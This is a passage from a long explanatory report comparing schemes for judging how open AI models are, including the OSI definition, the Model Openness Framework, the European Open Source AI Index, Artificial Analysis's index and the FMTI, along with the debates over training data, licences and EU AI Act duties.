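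According to the thread's first message, collecting and curating the data seems to be most of the work for many models. Outsiders can't contribute to that work if they can't see the data, so withholding it also limits the collaboration that open source was supposed to make possible.

For Debian this was a practical question, because its volunteers have to decide which files to distribute. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed that models released without their original training data or program should not count as meeting the project's free-software guidelines, even if they had a suitable licence. The proposal, set out in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), would keep such models out of "main", the principal section of Debian's archive, but left open whether they could go into the "non-free" section. According to its appendix, these models might still satisfy the Initiative's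 definition.

Eight developers seconded the proposal. A main argument against it was the cost and difficulty of hosting the raw data. Allbery agreed that this was a serious practical problem but didn't think it justified giving up the principle, even where the original developer had thrown the data away. Others disagreed about the principle itself. One participant argued that a model derives from the training software, not the data. Another replied that models can often reproduce copyrighted works almost word for word.

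Allbery would go further than the proposal. Allbery thinks using other people's photographs to train a program to recognise cats is probably fair use, but that the program can't be free software unless the photographers consent, because otherwise nobody could redistribute the labelled photographs as its source. Allbery also thinks training large language models on artists' work without permission should be illegal except for private use. Someone who holds this view won't be troubled by the Initiative's warning that a strict rule would leave few open-source models.

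Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying the community was "underprepared to vote". Allbery called this the right decision and admitted to having thought the matter through less thoroughly than it had seemed. A later Debian resolution went to a vote in August 2026, but it concerned whether contributors may use language models in their work for the project. Debian therefore hasn't decided whether a model without its training data can be free.

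### Which models pass, and what has happened since 2024

Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on existing models. The Initiative reports these results as a learning exercise and says they are not certifications:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
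| Did not pass | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

Other lists based on the definition don't match this one. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for organisations that manage open-source software, published slides from January 2025 that give BLOOM, StarCoder and Falcon as examples of open-source AI, without the reservation about their terms. The slides also list IBM's Granite among the models that don't comply. A catalogue would therefore mark BLOOM as open source if its compiler copied the slides, but not if the compiler used the Initiative's answers.

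Meta publicly rejected the definition. The company objected that no single definition exists, according to slides from an Initiative meeting published in the Joomla Community Magazine (2025). Open Future saw Meta's response as a sign that the definition was already putting pressure on companies that call partly open models open source. If so, the pressure had limited effect, since the Initiative still complained in its 2025 report that many people say "open source AI" when they mean only open weights, though it also noted that the makers of Granite and DeepSeek-R1 had been releasing more of their training code and infrastructure.

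Open Future considered training datasets the closest thing an AI system has to source code. It thought the Initiative should have kept the term "open source" for models with open data and found another name for the rest. Failing that, it favoured several tiers, distinguished partly by data sharing.

A year later, FOSS Force (2025), a news site about free and open-source software, reported that Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, two well-known figures in the field, still opposed the definition. Some critics objected to the lack of a data requirement, and others to applying the term "open source" to AI at all. The Initiative had replied that version 1.0 was a necessary starting point that could be changed later.

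Those changes have been slow to come. At a conference in 2025, the Initiative's representatives planned to give its board recommendations for an updated version, according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). In November 2026, two years after the first release, the Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced that the organization had held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. The version on its website was still 1.0.

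## The view that openness comes in degrees

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, and the BigScience project released BloomZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions. Both models carried the label "open source". In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) compared the two releases part by part. BigScience had published the training code, the weights, a detailed account of the training data and several peer-reviewed papers. Meta had published scripts for running its model but no training code. It required people to fill in a form to get the weights, and it described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

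The shared label hides these differences, and so does the Open Source Initiative's yes-or-no test, which neither Llama 2 nor BLOOM passed. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that openness is composite, because a release has many parts, and gradient, because a developer can open each part fully, partly or not at all. In a later article, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld compare openness to press freedom, which has several parts, rather than to temperature, which has only one. The World Press Freedom Index, for example, ranks countries by combining separate judgements about matters such as politics and law. Similarly, people can ask both how open a model is and which parts of it are open.

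### Open-washing

Open-washing means calling a model open while withholding what critics think the word requires. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse believe that any test based on a single feature encourages it. If the licence is the only test, a company can release its weights under an approved licence, withhold the data and code, and still get credit for being open source.

They also describe a practice they call "release by blogpost", in which a company announces an open model in a blog post with a table comparing its test scores with those of rivals it has chosen. The table looks scientific, but the company has avoided peer review and detailed documentation. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and 01.AI all announced models as open source in this way.

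Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expect the term "open source" to weaken as "fair trade" did. Fair-trade coffee began as a way to get farmers better terms, but multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé then adopted the label and diluted the standard. They fear that open-washing will draw funding away from small projects that publish everything and mislead researchers about which models they can examine. They document the companies' claims thoroughly but do not measure these harms.

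If a single label is the problem, the solution is to rate each part of a release separately. Three public schemes do this, and they differ in who rates the parts and how they combine the ratings.

### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, published the Model Openness Framework in March 2024. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two ideas that people tend to mix when they call a model "open". *Completeness* is how many parts of a model the developer has released. *Openness* is whether the licence on each part lets people use, study, change and share it freely.

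In the framework, only completeness comes in degrees. Le Hors (2026), a co-chair of the group that maintains it, calls openness a "binary property" of each component in the talk *MOT*. The framework is therefore as strict about licences as the Open Source Initiative, but it judges each component separately. White and colleagues call BLOOM "source-available" rather than open, because its licence restricts some uses.

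The framework has 17 components, and it sorts models into three classes according to which of them the developer has released:

| Class | What the developer must release | What people can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use, change and share the model, train it further, build products on it |
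| II: Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data | Understand the training and check the developer's test results |
| I: Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it, and weights saved during training | Audit the model from end to end and reproduce a similar one |

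A data card summarises a dataset, as a model card summarises a model. Three further components are optional: sample outputs, supporting software and extra technical details about the model. The last of the 17 components is a small configuration file that lists the others and their licences.

The framework requires code to have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. For documents, it recommends CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. For weights, it recommends a licence written for data but also accepts approved software licences such as Apache 2.0. White and colleagues reason that weights are data, and that most permissive software licences don't mention data directly. They worry that a developer could exploit this gap to demand royalties once many people depended on a model. They describe this as an untested legal grey area. The Linux Foundation has since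 introduced OpenMDW, a permissive licence meant to cover all the materials in a model release.

Training data is the exception. Other people own the copyright in most of the text used to train language models, so the developer usually has no right to license it. A Class I developer must provide the data but can do so under any licence or none. White and colleagues contradict this in their list of limitations, where they say the framework requires an open licence for data. Le Hors also says every component must have an open licence. Someone assessing a model for Class I would have to decide which rule to follow, and the stricter one would exclude most models trained on text from the web.

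White and colleagues chose classes over a calculated score because classes show developers what to publish next. A developer with a Class III model can see that it needs to add its training code, evaluation code and evaluation data to reach Class II. Classes also prevent a developer from making up for missing weights with excellent documentation, since every class requires the weights.

The drawback is that a developer must meet every requirement of a class to qualify for it. A developer that published its training code but not its evaluation data would stay in Class III, the same class as one that had published neither. On a strict reading, a developer that released everything except a data card would get no class.

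The classes don't match the Open Source AI Definition either. A Class III model can come without training code, which the definition requires. A Class I model must come with its training data, whereas the definition accepts a description of the data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, reports that an April 2024 draft of the definition built on 11 of the framework's components.

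Developers rate their own models by listing everything they have released, matching each item to a component and checking its licence. They can then enter the results in an online form called the Model Openness Tool, which works out the class and supplies a badge to display with the model. White and colleagues cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence and so could not earn a badge.

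No central authority checks the developers' answers. Anyone who thinks a developer has misrepresented a model can file a dispute, and White and colleagues expect false claims to damage the developer's reputation. They acknowledge that the system depends on honesty. That is a weakness in a tool that Le Hors presents as a way to fight open-washing, because a company willing to mislead people in a blog post could also do so on the form. But the form makes a false claim easier to expose, since the company has to say exactly which components it released and under which licences.

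### The European Open Source AI Index

The academics behind the European index prefer to have outsiders do the rating. The index began in July 2023 at Radboud University in the Netherlands as Opening Up ChatGPT. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse set out its aims in *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), which were to identify the main dimensions of openness, survey the models that claimed to be open, and build a platform for tracking them.

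They had reason to expect patchy disclosure. In an earlier survey they cite of 400 AI papers, about a third shared their test data, 8% shared source code, and only one shared its training, validation and test data along with its results.

Opening Up ChatGPT soon covered more than 50 models, and in February 2025 its founders relaunched it as the European Open Source AI Index, with filters and guides. A small team of academics and community members maintains the index as a non-profit resource.

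Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 paper defines 14 dimensions, and a model can be open, partial or closed on each. Several refer to instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a base model to follow requests. The table shows what a text model needed in order to count as fully open:

| Group | Dimension | Requirement for "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Code | All the code for data processing and training is available |
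| | Base model data | All the training data is open to inspection |
| | Base model weights | The weights are available, and the training procedure is open to inspection |
| | Instruction-tuning data | All of it is open to inspection |
| | Instruction-tuned weights | The final weights are fully available |
| Documentation | Code | Documentation covers all the code |
| | Architecture | Documentation covers the system and the training set-up |
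| | Preprint | An archived paper covers every part of the system |
| | Paper | Peer-reviewed work covers every part of the system |
| | Model card | It covers architecture, training, tuning and evaluation |
| | Datasheet | It covers how the developer collected and selected the data |
| Access | Package | People can install the model from a software repository |
| | API | Access is unrestricted, apart from security limits |
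| | Licence | An approved open-source licence or a Responsible AI License covers the whole system |

Most image generators have no instruction tuning. For these, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced the two instruction-tuning dimensions with watermarking, which marks a picture as artificial, and prompt moderation, which blocks certain requests. Both dimensions measure disclosure rather than safety, so a developer that clearly states that its model adds no watermark gets full marks on the first. *MusGO* (2025) adapts the same framework to models that generate music.

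For the 2024 survey, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for systems marketed as open source and considered only information from the systems' makers. Anyone can propose a judgement on one of the index's dimensions, with a link to evidence such as a paper or code repository. A specialist reviews each proposal before the index publishes it. The records are public, so a company that disagrees with a judgement can see the evidence for it.

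To rank the models, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse score each of 14 dimensions as 1 for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed, then add up the unweighted scores. The total doesn't show which dimensions are open. A model that is fully open on seven dimensions and closed on the other seven scores 7 out of 14, and so does a model that is partly open on all 14. The first might be very useful to someone who needs exactly those seven things, while the second might not meet anyone's needs.

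The survey covered 40 text generators and six image generators. Among the text generators, OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and AmberChat came closest to full openness. About the bottom third offered weights and little else, and some of these were barely more open than ChatGPT, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse included as a closed reference point. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all had models in the lower ranks. Most models in the bottom half came with only a generic description of their training data. Few developers had published peer-reviewed papers.

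Stable Diffusion was by far the most open of the image generators. Outsiders examined its training data and found legal problems and deeply disturbing content. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that only Stable Diffusion had been open to this kind of scrutiny. A developer that discloses its data can therefore get a worse reputation than one that hides it, which gives companies another reason not to disclose theirs.

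Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that their assessment of training data is fairly superficial. Developers often combine and edit enormous datasets without documenting each step, so it is easier for a reviewer to confirm that a description exists than to confirm that it is complete.

By 27 August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index had 123 entries, many of them for a family of models rather than a single one. The entries covered text, images, code, video and audio. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, ranked highest, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, were at the bottom. Anyone can download the scores as a spreadsheet.

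The criteria have changed since the 2024 paper. In 2024 a model could get full marks with a Responsible AI License, which bans harmful uses. By December 2025 the licence criterion in the European Open Source AI Index covered only licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. In August 2026 the index's filters listed 12 features, which did not include the software package or the API.

### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

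The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025 so that people could weigh openness against capability. Its own staff rate each model from information that the developer has made public. They score six components from 0 to 3:

| Component | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Closed, no API | Closed, API hides some output | Closed, API shows all output | Downloadable |
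| Licence for weights | Closed, or no commercial use | Commercial use with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
| Access to training data | Little or no disclosure | Some detail about sources | Full account of sources, much of the data shared | All data shared |
| Licence for training data | No commercial use, or no substantial data shared | Commercial use with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
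| Disclosure of method | Little or none | Architecture only | Limited technical detail | Full technical detail |
| Code and its licence | No code | Software frameworks disclosed and available | Full training code or guide | Full training code or guide, commercial use allowed |

Each of the two data components combines a score for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text, with a score for post-training, which includes instruction tuning. For example, Artificial Analysis gives Mistral's Magistral Small 1.2 a 0 for access to its pre-training data and a 1 for access to its post-training data, so the model gets 0.5 for that component.

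The highest possible total is six times 3, or 18. Artificial Analysis converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100:

index = 100 × total ÷ 18

The next table gives three worked cases. The first is an imaginary release with permissively licensed weights, limited technical detail, and no data or code. The other two are real models, with the component scores that Artificial Analysis gives as examples in its specification.

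| Component | Weights and little else | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (NVIDIA) | OLMo 3 (AI2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for weights | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Access to training data | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Licence for training data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of method | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Code and its licence | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total out of 18 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Index | 44 | 67 | 89 |

The last two results match the scores that Artificial Analysis (2025) announced at the launch, when OLMo led the index. OLMo lost only two points, both because people who reuse its training data must credit the source. The Open Source Initiative would not object to this requirement, as open-source licences often include it. The Initiative treats limits on use as more serious, but Artificial Analysis gives 2 points to a licence that needs no attribution but may limit use in other ways, and only 1 to a licence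 that allows commercial use with attribution.

The rules are also quite generous to closed models. A developer gets 2 points for access if its API shows everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and only one more if people can download the weights. Closed models fall further behind open-weight models on the licence component, where they score 0.

When a developer builds on another company's model, that company's licence or secrecy may limit the new model's score. When a developer updates its own model, Artificial Analysis counts only what the developer says about the new version, though the developer may declare that some parts haven't changed. A developer that forgets to say this could lose points without having become more secretive.

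Artificial Analysis doesn't assume that a higher openness score is always better. It accepts that developers may have good reasons to withhold something, such as safety, competition, or because they are allowed to train on some data but not to disclose it.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a related project by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies rather than models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how each company built its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Many of the indicators don't depend on whether outsiders can download anything. For example, companies can earn points for disclosing how much energy they used in training or how they enforce their usage policies.

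The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies whose main models are open scored higher on average than the others, but they fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. This is good evidence for treating openness as composite, because three companies that release their weights disclosed less than the average company in the index.

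The average was 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues had since changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't show that every company became more secretive. The scores also depend on how much effort companies make. Those that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those for which the researchers had to gather the information. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse complained that the first edition, in 2023, didn't let outsiders examine and challenge individual data points.

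### Does a scale blur the line that matters?

Defenders of a yes-or-no definition, such as OpenForum Europe, object that a scale distracts people from the four freedoms. Excellent documentation, for example, won't make up for a licence that forbids commercial use.

The arithmetic of the Artificial Analysis index gives this objection some force. A developer that kept its weights closed but offered an API showing all the output, and published all its training data, methods and code without restrictions, would score 2 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14 out of 18, or 78 out of 100. A developer that released its weights under a permissive licence and disclosed nothing else would score 6 out of 18, or 33 out of 100. The first case is unlikely in practice, but it shows that adding up points can rank a model nobody can download far above one with freely available weights.

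Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that a yes-or-no test is easier to corrupt than a graded one. In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, they call a licence and its definition "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbyists. A company that wanted to look open on 14 dimensions would have to win the argument on each one with public evidence.

That reply is weaker if someone turns the scale into a yes-or-no decision. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest that regulators could set a cut-off on the scale, but companies would then lobby over it. They themselves predict that companies will push for the dimensions that are easiest to satisfy to count most.

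A better reply is that people can get a yes-or-no answer from a detailed record, but not the other way round. Someone who cares only about licences can look at only that column of the European index. The Model Openness Framework goes further by requiring an acceptable licence before a component counts. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who look only at the total.

OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) favours the composite approach. It says the Open Source AI Definition didn't gain support and that measuring components separately is probably better. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, isn't a neutral observer, because it was Meta's partner for the launch of Llama 2, which fails the definition. OpenUK itself says Llama 2 was never open source and prefers to call it "open innovation".

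### Who decides how much each part counts?

People who accept that openness comes in degrees may still disagree about how much each part of a release should count. In the 2024 version of the European ranking, a peer-reviewed paper counted as much as the final weights. That may suit a scientist who wants to know how a developer built a model, but it makes little sense for someone who wants to run the model at home.

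*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members judge openness mostly by what they can do with the released files, above all the weights. It argues that critics who focus on formal definitions risk missing how partly open releases help people build things. It still supports guarding against misuse of the term "open source", but asks for more precision about what counts as open-washing. On this evidence, counting every component equally gives too little credit to the weights, which many users care about most.

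Small changes to the rules can also move a model a long way in a ranking. MPT, a 2023 model now listed under Databricks, was 25th of 120 in the European index in December 2025 and 69th of 123 in August 2026. The base model in its entry was the same both times. The most likely reason for the fall is that the index had dropped the software package and the API from its features, though reviewers may also have revised some judgements. Long stretches of both rankings are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many models are tied, so a model that lost a single point could fall dozens of places.

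Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weighting because it is simple and transparent, and don't claim that it is correct. They suggest that people who need to know exactly what is in the training data could give more weight to the dimensions that cover it. Since the scores are public, anyone can do this in a spreadsheet. Artificial Analysis likewise planned to publish its component scores alongside the total. Most people won't recalculate a ranking, so the compilers' choice of weights still has a large influence.

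White and colleagues avoid weightings by using classes, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) repeats their argument that this is more meaningful than a calculated index. But deciding what belongs in each class involves the same kind of judgement. The Model Openness Framework requires evaluation data for Class II but training data only for Class I, which suits someone checking test results better than someone looking for tampered training data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* also cites a study in which Paris and colleagues identified 98 distinct concepts of openness across fields. With so many meanings in use, no set of classes or weightings is likely to suit everyone.

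## How the same models fare under rival criteria

The table compares Olmo 3 from the non-profit research institute Ai2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2, Meta's Llama 4, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results marked † are worked out from a scheme's rules and public information about the model. The rest come from the scheme's compilers.

| Scheme | Olmo 3 | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
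|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only view | Open† | Open† | Open† | Open, after an application† | Closed† |
| Epoch AI's access field | Unrestricted† | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Restricted use† | API access |
| Seven-level gradient | Fully open† | Open-weight† | Open-weight† | Open-weight | API access† |
| Open Source AI Definition | Probably passes† | Fails† | Fails† | Fails† | Fails† |
| Model Openness Framework | Class I† | No class, or Class III† | No class, or Class III† | No class† | No class† |
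| European Open Source AI Index, place out of 123 | 4 | 61 | 74 | 86 | Not listed |
| Artificial Analysis, 0 to 100 | 89 | 39–44† | 44† | 28–39† | 11† |

The calculated Artificial Analysis scores are based on the assumption that the developer gets no points for training code. A score is given as a range when a vague description of the data or method could earn different numbers of points. Under the Model Openness Framework, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2 reach Class III only if an assessor accepts a few sentences about the training data as a data card.

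Every scheme puts Olmo 3 at or near the top, because Ai2 published everything a scheme might require. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to the training code and to the data for each stage of training. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B* page, the code and the model have an Apache 2.0 licence. No scheme counts Claude Sonnet 4.5 as open. The schemes disagree about the three models whose developers published the weights but very little about the data.

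### Where the licence counts, and how often

Llama 4's result depends most on the scheme. It counts as open if only the weights matter, but Meta's licence disqualifies it under both the Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework, whatever else Meta might publish. Artificial Analysis grades licences by degree and gives Llama 4's one point out of three, so the model loses only two of 18 possible points because of Meta's conditions.

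According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry, people who want the weights must sign Meta's licence and hand over a large amount of personal information. This one decision by Meta may lower the model's score on three criteria. The reviewers note it under both the base model's weights and the final model's weights, and they record under "licences" that the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise the licence. Artificial Analysis gives Llama 4 full marks for access to the weights because the public can download them. These requirements are a small nuisance for most companies, but they matter to anyone who needs to stay anonymous or whom Meta turns down.

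The schemes may also disagree about gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, which both have permissive licences and undisclosed data. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek V3.2 two points out of three for describing its method, which puts it level with gpt-oss-120b or slightly ahead. The European Open Source AI Index ranks gpt-oss-120b 13 places higher. Documentation is a likely reason, since the European index has a separate criterion for model cards and Artificial Analysis does not. The European index's reviewers call OpenAI's model card detailed, but the index's *DeepSeek V3* entry, which covers the predecessor of V3.2, describes a basic summary without information on intended uses, biases or limitations.

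Because of the apparent ties in the European ranking, the 25 places between gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 may represent only a few points.

### Points for a closed model

A closed model needs more than a paid service to earn two of Artificial Analysis's three access points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets two because its API shows the model's reasoning, GPT-5.1 gets one because OpenAI hides the raw reasoning, and Grok 4 Heavy gets none because it had no API. With no points for licence, data, method or code, these three models would score 11, 6 and 0 out of 100. The lowest score Artificial Analysis reports is 6, which it gives to OpenAI's o3 among others.

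The distinction is useful to a developer who wants to record how a model reached an answer, but someone who wants to run the model privately can ignore the points.

Claude is missing from the European index, which grew out of a survey of models marketed as open source. Proton's Lumo is included, in last place, although Dingemanse and Liesenfeld report that nothing about it was open when they reviewed it. A closed product can therefore appear in the index, but only if its company calls it open.

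### Models built on other models

Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model from the AI company Skywork, ranked 15th in the European index in August 2026. Skywork made it by further training a DeepSeek model that was a version of Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek's R1 ranked 66th and Qwen 118th.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Skywork-OR1* entry explains the model's high ranking. The reviewers found no documentation of the base model's training data, which counts against Skywork-OR1 on one criterion. They gave Skywork credit for its own training data, code, documentation, preprint and datasheet. The model also gets credit for its base model's weights, although DeepSeek published those. Among the criteria still in use in 2026, the only other clear gaps are the lack of a peer-reviewed paper and an unspecified licence for the model.

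Other derivatives also ranked above the models they were built on. Ai2's Tülu, built on Llama 3.1, was 33rd, while Llama 3.1 was 89th. OpenChat, built on Llama 3, was 26th, while Llama 3 was 117th. But building on someone else's model doesn't guarantee a high place. Cogito, which uses DeepSeek V3's base model, was 116th. A derivative's rank seems to depend on how much its developer disclosed about its own work.

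Artificial Analysis may mark a derivative down because of its base model. NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Super 49B gets one point out of three for pre-training data and one for post-training data, the same scores as Llama 3.3 70B. The European index, by contrast, ranks the Llama Nemotron family 38th and its base model, Llama 3.3, 112th.

The rule is less severe than it sounds. If Skywork-OR1 got nothing for pre-training data and full marks for everything else, each of the two data components would average 1.5:

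3 + 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 + 3 = 15 out of 18, or 83 out of 100

That is a maximum, since Skywork-OR1 could also lose points for method and code because of its base model's secrecy. Losing all three code points would lower the maximum to 67.

The European approach is fair to Skywork, which can't publish data it never had. But most of what a derivative has learned usually comes from its base model, so a high rank could mislead someone who wants to trace the model's behaviour to its training data. That person would need to look up the base model too.

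### How much the training data counts

Training data accounts for six of the 18 points in the Artificial Analysis index, so a developer that discloses nothing about its data can't score above 67 out of 100. In the European index, three of the 12 criteria concern data, or a quarter of the total if all criteria count equally. A model that fails the data requirement can't qualify under the Open Source AI Definition or for Class I of the Model Openness Framework, whatever its other strengths. Epoch AI's access field doesn't cover data, so gpt-oss-120b can get the best possible classification there despite receiving less than half marks from Artificial Analysis.

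The schemes also differ in how they treat developers who can't legally share their data, a common problem in music, where other people own the rights to most recordings. *MusGO*, the music version of the European framework, counts such data as fully open if the developer gives details of every source. Artificial Analysis would probably give the same release only one point out of three for pre-training data, because two points require the developer to share more than a trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

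### Can one ranking serve everyone?

The researchers behind MusGO asked their own field which criteria mattered. Over eight weeks, 110 people connected with music information retrieval, the study of music by computer, rated 11 criteria from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (very relevant). These were the median ratings:

| Median rating | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 5 | Source code, training data, model weights |
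| 4 | Code documentation, architecture, papers, model card, datasheet, licence |
| 3 | Software package, API |

After the survey, the researchers revised the list to eight essential and five desirable criteria. Only the essential ones count towards a model's score, and code, data and weights count double. The licence counts half as much as the weights, though it can disqualify a model on its own under the Open Source AI Definition.

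The respondents were mostly male academics in Europe and North America, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers want than of what musicians do. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *MusGU+* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues, 2026), rated ten music generators on how easily musicians can adapt them to their own recordings, fit them into their usual way of working and control the results. Neutone Morpho, a proprietary tool, was among the best on all three. Musicians can train it by dragging and dropping files, without a graphics processor, though the company restricts what they may do with the trained model. Several research models come with a way to retrain them, but retraining takes far more data, computing power or technical skill.

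Being proprietary didn't make a tool useful either. Suno and Udio did poorly, and Udio doesn't let people download the music they generate. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can capture how well these systems suit different musicians, so they let users sort and filter the results instead. They haven't yet tested the framework in a formal study with musicians, so it's unclear how well the ratings match musicians' experience.

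A guide for users of the European index extends the argument to other fields. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, describes what each one tends to need:

- Researchers need code, data, weights and documentation so that they can repeat results.
- Lawyers care about licences and about records of where the data came from.
- Banks and hospitals need models that their own staff and regulators can audit.
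- Security specialists want detailed internal records but may not want to publish them.
- Artists and musicians care about rights, credit and the origin of the training material.

The guide doesn't assign numerical weights to these needs. Kalra nevertheless concludes that full scientific openness, with data, code, model weights and methods available, serves everyone best. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the guide's account of security, where full publication might help attackers. It also doesn't follow for a bank, which might get what it needs from a closed developer that opened its records to auditors. No public openness index would give the developer credit for opening its records in this way.

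Paris and colleagues counted 98 concepts of openness, but people don't necessarily need a separate ranking for each, because different criteria can produce the same order. Olmo 3 does well under almost any of the schemes. One ranking can therefore identify the most and least open releases for most purposes, but it is a poor guide to the models in between, where people have to decide which missing parts they can do without.

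### Choosing a scheme

| Practical question | Most useful scheme | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|
| Can people run the model on their own machines? | Epoch AI's access field | How much memory the model needs |
| Can a company sell a product built on it? | The licence score from Artificial Analysis | The licence itself, and the base model's licence |
| Is everyone free to use, study, change and share it? | Open Source AI Definition | Whether the description of the data is good enough |
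| Can outsiders check the developer's test results? | Model Openness Framework, Class II | Whether the developer rated itself accurately |
| Can outsiders repeat the training? | Model Openness Framework, Class I | The cost of the computing |
| What has the developer disclosed, and where? | European Open Source AI Index | The base model's entry |
| How does a model's openness compare with its ability? | Artificial Analysis | The component scores |
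| Can a musician adapt it to their own recordings? | *MusGU+* | How well the controls work in practice |

A government may have to ask several of these questions at once. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, recommends the Model Openness Framework for judging whether an AI system is open enough to be a digital public good. The report also calls for separate evidence about the system's public value, its risks and whether the public sector is ready to use it.

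### Testing the schemes against results

The schemes' compilers justify their criteria mainly by argument or, for MusGO, by an opinion survey. Better evidence would show whether a high score predicts what people can do with a model or find out about it.

The European ranking placed Qwen sixth from last in August 2026 despite its huge number of derivatives, so a low rank does not always mean little reuse. A fair test of whether the scores predict reuse would record each model's scores on the day of release and count its derivatives a year later. It would compare models of similar size and ability, because those also affect which models people choose. If the licence score alone predicted the number of derivatives better than the total score did, companies and governments interested in reuse could ignore the other scores.

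Testing whether models can be reproduced requires an experiment, in which independent teams could retrain several small models from everything the developers published and measure how closely the results matched the originals. The Model Openness Framework implies that the teams should succeed far more often with Class I models than with Class II ones. A model built on another would need a separate result for each stage of its training. For example, Skywork calls its release "a fully reproducible reference", and a team might well be able to repeat Skywork's own stage, but nobody could rebuild the underlying DeepSeek model from what Skywork published.

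Scrutiny is harder to measure, because counting published audits would favour famous models. Researchers could instead plant a known fault, such as a back door, in several small models and give auditors different sets of materials. If auditors with the training data found the fault much more often than those with only the weights and a good model card, that would support schemes that emphasise data heavily.

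An easier check would be to compare openness scores with independent judgements of the documents. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* grades 64 public summaries on how developers provide the information and whether it is sufficient for the people who need it. If models with high openness scores often had summaries graded low for usefulness, reviewers would probably be rewarding developers for publishing documents without checking how much those documents explain.

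## What the open-source label changes under European law

Unlike openness indexes, the European Union's AI Act is binding on developers. It places lighter duties on some open-source models than on other models. A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to prepare documents for regulators and customers or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A developer that wrongly assumes its model qualifies risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

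### The duties and the exemption

These duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text or speech, or generate images or video from a written prompt. Training Llama 2-70B took about 8 × 10²³ operations, which exceeds that threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much computing its training took. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

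The provider is normally the developer, even if it gives the model away through a site such as Hugging Face. Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the extra training takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be roughly 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so hardly anyone who adapts the model will have duties of their own.

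The table combines the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, with those the guidelines describe.

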